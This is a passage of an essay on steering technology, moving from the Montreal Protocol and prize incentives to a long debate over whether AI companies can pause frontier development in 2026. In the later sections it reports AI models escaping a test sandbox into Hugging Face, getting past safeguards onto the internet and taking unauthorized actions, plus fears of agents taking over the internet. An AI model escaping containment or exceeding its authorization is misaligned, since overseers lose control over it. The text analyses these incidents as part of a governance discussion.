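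The renewable energy industry now depends much less on support. More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plants in the same markets, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). The comparison somewhat overstates solar power's advantage, because a coal plant can also run at night. But Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that large batteries cost about 95 percent less than in 2010. These changes roughly match the prediction by Acemoglu and colleagues that, after enough support, buyers would choose the clean technology for their own benefit.

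### The Montreal Protocol

Companies once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes but stopped most of this work around 1980. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, and without new regulation few customers had reason to buy them.

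In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. DuPont resumed its research into substitutes, and in 1986 it said they could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The following year governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later decided to end nearly all production by 1996, and gave poorer countries until 2010.

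A limit on every producer changed what DuPont could earn. CFCs were cheap and their patents had long expired, but a company good at chemical research could patent new ways to make the substitutes and charge more for them. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont had come to see regulation as a commercial opportunity. But scientists had published stronger evidence of ozone loss less than two weeks before the announcement, so profit may not have been DuPont's only reason.

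The United States also began taxing the main CFCs in 1990, at $1.37 a pound. Electronics companies found they could clean many circuit boards with water, or change the soldering so that the boards didn't need cleaning, and some saved money. This weakens the test that Barnett and colleagues propose, which sets aside cases of restraint where a technology has good substitutes. Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on whether anyone has had a reason to look for one, and CFCs had few good substitutes when the campaign against them began.

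A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken customers away from member countries. To prevent this, members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990. They later stopped selling CFCs to non-members and stopped buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits anyway.

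Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and that staying outside the treaty costs it 0.4 in lost trade for every percent of the world market that belongs to members. If members have 20 percent of the market, staying out costs 8, so the country stays out. If they have 30 percent, staying out costs 12, so the country joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries. The trade measures turned a possible prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. The treaty took effect only once countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so that enough countries would move together.

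South Korea, which depended heavily on exports, joined in 1992, probably in large part because of these measures. China and India joined after rich countries had set up a fund to pay for the change. Every country now belongs. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Some factories violated the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government took action. Monitoring stations can detect CFCs in the air thousands of miles from their source, which makes the treaty much easier to enforce than one on biological weapons. A few large companies also made most of the world's CFCs, and CFCs were only a small part of their business, whereas an agreement to give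 up oil would threaten the main income of entire countries.

### Steering prestige

Governments can tax profits, but they do not collect or distribute most of the esteem that people win. Congleton (1989), in *Efficient status seeking*, asked whether societies can replace wasteful status contests with useful ones. As the writer Rob Henderson explains the argument, competition between two scientists gives other people knowledge, while competition between two climbers to reach a higher peak gives them little.

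Congleton thinks two pressures favour useful contests. People outside a contest have a reason to suppress it if it harms them, as many societies did with duelling. Competitors also often prefer a contest that brings them something besides rank. For instance, a rich family that gives a charity ball can show off its wealth and help a hospital at the same time. These pressures are weaker when a whole society competes for the same kind of status, such as wealth or religious zeal, because hardly anybody is outside the contest, and people who dislike it may keep quiet because they would lose their income or reputation if they left.

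*Polycentric status contests* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of markets, predicting that they will break a single ranking into many competing ones. Someone who ranks low among lawyers might rank high among gardeners. But the paper also argues that governments often protect a dominant ranking. Duelling is a good example of Congleton's argument, but he didn't show that societies usually move in the direction he describes. In Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model, companies move the opposite way, devoting ever more research to status goods.

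Studies of prizes provide more systematic evidence. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) examined a century of contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held for new farm machinery, starting in 1839. The society often chose its subjects by a fixed rotation, so its choices did not simply follow inventors' existing interests. Prizes attracted many more competitors and raised the quality of patents in the chosen subjects, and medals had more effect than money. Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021) found that scientific topics associated with a prize had 40 percent more papers over the next five to ten years than similar topics without one. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, so the prizes probably did not cause the whole difference.

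Journals can also raise the reward for coming second. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers submitted up to six months after a rival had published the same result. This policy addresses editors' preference for novelty, the main source of the penalty that Hill and Stein measured. In the earlier example of two scientists who choose between six months of work and a year, both hurry because the loser gets only half as much credit as the winner. If the loser got more than about 64 percent of the winner's credit, both would do better to take the year.

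Structural biologists also overestimate how much they lose by coming second, so a journal's promise might slow them down partly by correcting this mistake. The promise would have less effect on scientists who want to be first for its own sake, or whose employers count only the first paper.

Esteem may be harder to use against harmful activities. *Social Rewards, Externalities and Stable Preferences* presents a model in which social rewards can lead people to do more of what helps others, but cannot lead them to do less of what harms others. The history of embryo editing suggests that this is too pessimistic. He Jiankui's disgrace seems to have helped deter other scientists, although his prison sentence may also have deterred them.

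### Choosing what should come first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed using such influence to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. It can reduce the danger even if every technology eventually arrives.

Suppose a tool for designing deadly viruses will arrive in 20 years, and a way to make vaccines against them within days will arrive in 25. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent in each of the five years between, the total risk is about 10 percent. If extra funding brings the vaccine method forward by three years and restrictions delay the tool by two, both arrive in year 22 and the dangerous period disappears.

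Drago defends the idea by pointing to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported before it could compete with coal. He also cites the American Moon landings. They are good evidence that a government can bring a technology forward by decades, but the United States pursued them mainly to compete with the Soviet Union for prestige, not to protect anyone.

Drago adds that the worse a technology's side effects are, the larger the market for a substitute becomes. This is true when the people harmed are the ones who would buy the substitute. But most of the harm from burning coal falls on people other than those buying the electricity, so solar power needed decades of public support.

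Critics also doubt that anyone can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. A country with a good enough missile shield, for example, could attack others without fearing retaliation. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also backfire if it makes a dangerous technology safe enough that people start using it. These are good reasons to examine each case, but they apply to some technologies more than others. Better hospital ventilation, for instance, seems unlikely to help anyone attack a city.

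CFCs are a more troubling example, because they were once the safer alternative. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley breathed in a CFC and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. A committee that wanted to promote safe technologies would probably have given him a prize. Nobody knew that CFCs endangered the ozone layer for more than forty years, and by then people around the world relied on them.

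David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. He thought better forecasts would not solve it, and advised people to choose technologies they could correct or abandon cheaply if the choice turned out to be wrong. For example, a town that buys twenty small generators can replace them one at a time, which it could not do with one huge power station.

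The dilemma makes it hard to decide when to tax a technology. In the example of the two engines, waiting ten years to learn more raises the necessary tax from 50 to 86 percent, but a government that acts sooner may tax the wrong engine. It can limit this risk by taxing the harm instead of a particular design, since a tax on pollution still makes sense if an unexpected engine turns out to be the cleanest.

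Delay sometimes has causes other than ignorance. Midgley had also discovered that adding lead to petrol makes engines run more smoothly. Several workers died of lead poisoning while making the additive in 1923 and 1924, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes might poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol for cars anyway, and Algeria became the last country to end its sale in 2021. People had some warning while change was still easy, but the companies that profited from lead had more influence than the doctors.

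### Where steering stops working

A tax has little effect on competitors it does not cover. Akcigit and colleagues found that some American inventors moved to another state when their own raised taxes, and a laboratory can move to another country. Ostrom's fishermen could stop a neighbour who took a fishing spot out of turn, but no government has similar power over all the world's laboratories. Proposals to pace AI development face the same difficulty.

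Steering can spread to other countries without a world authority if the favoured technology becomes cheap enough. Acemoglu and colleagues also modelled two countries and found that regulation in the richer one alone might prevent an environmental disaster if clean and dirty products are close substitutes. A country that doesn't care about the climate may still buy Chinese solar panels because they are cheap. But a government that wants a weapon for its destructive power will not accept a harmless substitute, however cheap it is.

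Even a world authority could not always separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air. Fertiliser made this way now helps grow the food of roughly half the world's people. During the First World War, when the British navy cut Germany off from natural nitrates in Chile, the same process supplied German explosives factories. Any subsidy for the fertiliser chemistry would also have supported the production of explosives.

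Drug research has a similar problem. An American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used software that designed new molecules and penalised any that were likely to be poisonous. In an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022, its researchers made the software reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that the software predicted would be even deadlier. Making the poisons would still have taken chemicals, equipment and skill, which a government can control more easily than knowledge. But the company needed the knowledge, because chemists have to learn what makes a molecule poisonous to avoid designing poisonous drugs.

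## If one AI company stops, will others build it anyway?

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was relying on the argument's third step, that abstaining changes nothing because a rival will take your place. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

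Dario Amodei and several colleagues reasoned in much the same way when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more carefully. So did Musk when he started xAI in 2023. These founders all expected to do better than the existing AI companies, but their new companies also added to the competition.

Altman was probably right that Google would have built such systems without him. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had given the public very little access to LaMDA when ChatGPT came out, but it opened a rival chatbot, Bard, within four months. Competition from OpenAI seems to have affected when people got the technology more than whether they did.

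The founders' emails also contain a little evidence about motives. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress". That month he also wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within nine months "to show that we are for real", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He hoped talented researchers would take notice, so he seems to have wanted prestige largely to help OpenAI hire.

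OpenAI could not always offer the most money. In early 2016 it offered new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while Facebook was paying one person OpenAI hoped to hire $800,000 a year. Some recruits may have accepted lower pay, as the biologists in Stern's study did, but we can't tell whether they did so for the mission, the interesting work or the prestige of joining a famous team.

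According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority ownership and full control in 2017, then walked away when the others refused. OpenAI published this account while he was suing it, and wanting control is different from wanting esteem. Emails from a few founders are also weak evidence about the thousands of people who now work in AI laboratories.

### Replaceability comes in degrees

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. Few people or companies are completely replaceable or irreplaceable, so it is more useful to ask how much later the technology would arrive without them and who would build it instead.

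Suppose that company A would build a dangerous AI system in 24 months, B in 27 and C in 36.

| Who stops | When the system arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | – |
| B alone | 24 months | None |
| A alone | 27 months | 3 months |
| A and B | 36 months | 12 months |

If B stops alone, it doesn't delay the technology, because A builds it first. If A has already stopped, B can delay the technology by nine months by stopping too. A company that is fully replaceable while its rivals race can therefore become much less replaceable once some of them have stopped.

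A's decision to stop could also change how long B takes. B may need less than 27 months if A's researchers and customers move there, or more if B has been copying A's discoveries or hurrying because it fears A.

The effect of A stopping also depends on how careful B is. Suppose A's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and B's a 15 percent chance. Stopping would delay the system by three months but raise the risk by five percentage points, unless people used the time to make B's system safer. Their work would have to cut the risk by about 1.7 points a month to make up the difference. If B were as careful as A, any useful safety work in those three months would make the risk lower than if A had continued.

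### From "untenable" to a six-week delay

In January 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took much the same view as Altman had in 2015. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing the coming period as "both turbulent and inevitable". But he thought democracies could keep advanced chips from their rivals and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

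By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI and because progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. In July, during a test, OpenAI's models had escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The incident alarmed Amodei, who feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

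He still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

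1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that each side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but it was less willing to pause alone. In a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

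Competition between AI companies had not weakened since January, but Amodei had changed his view of the danger and of what people could do with more time. This fits the assurance games described earlier, in which competitors who become more afraid of a technology need less trust in each other before they will hold back.

Amodei's change of mind may also have been convenient. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead would benefit if everyone slowed down equally. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but thinks this is a reason not to let the industry regulate itself. Karpf also rejects the idea that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

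Anthropic and OpenAI had both already paused some work. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited a statement signed by AI company employees that summer for the pauses. The statement may have helped, but each company also had its own accidents to respond to. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got past its safeguards and onto the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

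On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. As an experiment, whenever a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it to help improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company's shares were nonetheless up about 8 percent in early trading.

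Amodei no longer claims that nobody can slow AI substantially, but he still claims that nobody can stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei also describes how one company's restraint can spread. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for talented people, and for their good opinion, can therefore favour caution as well as speed. But Amodei is describing his own recruits, who may have exaggerated how much they care about Anthropic's principles to get a job there.

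Amodei accepts that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

### What a delay buys

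The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The main reason is that Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods in smaller experiments and use them when the run starts.

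If the estimate is right, other work makes up for about 94 percent of the lost time. Much of that work happens inside Anthropic, so we can learn little from the figure about how quickly a rival would fill the gap if the company stopped all its research. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to successive models, slowing the process by which AI helps build better AI. The table gives the project's median estimates of how much a waiting period would delay two milestones if it stayed in force throughout that process. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

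| Waiting period | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are forecasts of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also measure only time, and Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend). That work could be worth more than a few days' delay. But gaining an extra year or two will require much stronger measures.

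### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, published *Against SURA*, which criticises a position he named after the advice to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters believe that AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others continue, that employees who care about alignment should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if their rivals do not.

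Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, so people must also prepare Plan C. As Buterin (2026) summarises this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, careful companies race to widen their lead, then agree to pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously capable. They put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

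Alexander's case rests on several premises, and his critics reject different ones. Mowshowitz accepts that a worldwide pause is unlikely, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But that premise settles little until we know how much safer the careful companies are. Suppose that humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving if there is a worldwide pause, and a 50 percent chance if careless companies win a race. Suppose also that careful companies could raise the chance of a worldwide pause from 20 to 30 percent by stopping, but would then have no chance of winning the race. The overall chances of survival are:

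| | A careful winner gives a 70% chance | A careful winner gives a 55% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies continue | 75% | 63% |
| Careful companies stop | 63.5% | 63.5% |

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who agree about politics can disagree about stopping. The careful companies should clearly continue if the chance is 70 percent, but if it is 55 percent they should stop, by a small margin.

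Plan C also depends on a lead being long enough to make AI safe. Decker (2026) defends this premise in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, whose founders argue that nobody can choose the path of technology. He argues that companies can take expensive safety precautions only if they are ahead, and that companies further behind would catch up during a pause and take more risks. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than even the American lead over China. If he is right, a company a few months ahead could not reduce the risk that much before its rivals caught up.

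Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, disputes that a company must give up its place in the race if it stops. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume that research if other companies did not follow. The company could define the pause to suit how its own teams work, then adapt the definition as others joined.

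Suppose such a company leads by three months and pauses for one. If its rivals carry on, its lead shrinks to two months. If they join the pause, everyone gains a year of delay. If a month of the company's lead is worth as much for safety as a month of general delay, the pause is worth trying when the chance that the others will join is above about 8 percent. If a month of its lead is worth three times as much, the chance has to be above 20 percent.

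This is a strong reply to the claim that a company that stops alone gives up everything. It is harder to know whether rivals would follow, or how long to wait for them. Alexander's preferred alternative, an agreement among companies to pause together, has a similar problem. Irving points out that a promise to pause if others do may be no easier to obtain than a pause, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

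A company's employees also decide for themselves whether to stop. Alexander worries that if the employees who care most about safety resign, the company will continue without them. Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit and explain why can do a lot to alert the public. He accepts that an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects more moderate versions to help on balance. An employee could also withdraw support from the race without quitting, by staying in a safety job and refusing to work on capabilities.

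### Would it be right for everyone?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. He sees little difference between Plan C and an open call to win the AI race, because in both, people who think they are the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side.

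If four companies each follow the rule "keep racing unless a more careful company is ahead", and each considers itself the most careful, all four will race. Plan C is supposed to end with a pause among the careful companies, but they would have to trust each other after years of competition, just when they were closest to winning.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. Alexander says he also prefers bargains that benefit everyone, but when people try to reach one and fail, he does not think they should press the better side to surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also votes for the party he considers the lesser evil and stays on Twitter although he hates it.

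Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own militia to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In the other, a deadly social network has a competitor that is just as deadly but promises to become safe once everyone has joined.

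Alexander's examples leave out his critics' main worry about AI, that a careful company might cause the disaster it wants to prevent. Ukraine does not risk destroying the world by defending itself. But Pace's Mexican example assumes a government that can arrest both groups. If governments can stop every dangerous AI project, they have little reason to spare the careful ones. Otherwise, Alexander is right that somebody will win and that it matters who does.

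### Could a pause become permanent?

Some opponents of a pause fear that AI progress would not recover afterward. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI has advanced so quickly because investors keep putting in more money. A pause would frighten them, and the momentum would be hard to rebuild. wolajacy sees this as a reason to continue now, because they consider a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

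Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. American nuclear power suggests there is some truth in both views, since orders stopped for almost thirty years and then interest revived.

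If wolajacy is right about investors, AI is much easier to stop than Altman thought in 2015. People can reasonably believe that a pause would do harm, or that it is impossible, but the first is not a reason to believe the second.

### Slowing down together

Nearly everyone in this dispute would prefer companies to slow down together. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind. The signers warn that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

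The signers ask for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, which probably made it easier for so many competitors to agree. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge could matter a great deal if each company is willing to slow down but doubts that its rivals are. Another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training without an agreement, although neither has stopped.

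There is also one clear case of a rival copying a voluntary step. When Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and also works inside Anthropic. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead, so this case is weak evidence that rivals would follow a long pause.

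Embedded evaluators can help companies trust each other by checking whether each company keeps its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. METR has no such power. Secrecy is another difficulty. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from a public report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

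### Technical obstacles

An agreement to slow down needs limits that outsiders can check. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that computing power is easier to limit than research into better algorithms. Companies train advanced AI on large numbers of chips from a very specialised supply chain, whereas a few researchers can work on an algorithm in private. As algorithms improve, any chips not covered by the limits become more useful.

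Suppose a country hides 5 percent of its computing power from inspectors, and better algorithms triple what it can do with each chip every year. In less than three years, the hidden chips can do as much as all its chips could at the start. If limits on research cut the yearly improvement to 50 percent, this takes more than seven years. Inspections that miss a few chips can therefore still delay the country by several years, but not indefinitely.

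Companies also need to know when it is safe to continue. One proposal would let a company proceed only after convincing outside auditors that its model will not cause serious harm. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors might approve unsafe systems because there is so much pressure to continue. Westover also compares the proposal to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than safety.

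### The antitrust suit

American law treats agreements between competitors to produce less as suspect, because they usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products. On 18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

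Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. Companies that slow down independently usually don't break antitrust law, even if each watches the others closely, so Anthropic's delay and Irving's conditional pause are legally safer than a joint promise. But the suit may discourage executives from saying openly that they would slow down if others did, and their rivals need that assurance.

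Congress could remove much of this antitrust obstacle by requiring every company to follow the same limits, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private deal. A formal exemption from antitrust law is more controversial. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about one in November, most of those who answered opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

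### Political obstacles

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions could protect the American lead, which he hopes to use to work on safety. But Chinese leaders may be less willing to cooperate if they think the United States is trying to keep them permanently behind.

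There are some signs that China might cooperate. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The government's economic planning agency also promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. Neither the essay nor the agency promised to slow AI down, but it is too early to assume that Chinese leaders will race regardless of what the United States does.

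Other international proposals are broader but weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI.

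Even governments that wanted a strict agreement would have reasons to hesitate. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that an international body with the power to approve new AI systems could concentrate too much power. Countries might also have to share secret algorithms so the body could judge whether a system was safe. The agreement could give authoritarian states an advantage if it held democracies back more.

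Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Irving's plan for a company is similar, and both plans depend on an uncertain judgement about whether the other side will follow.
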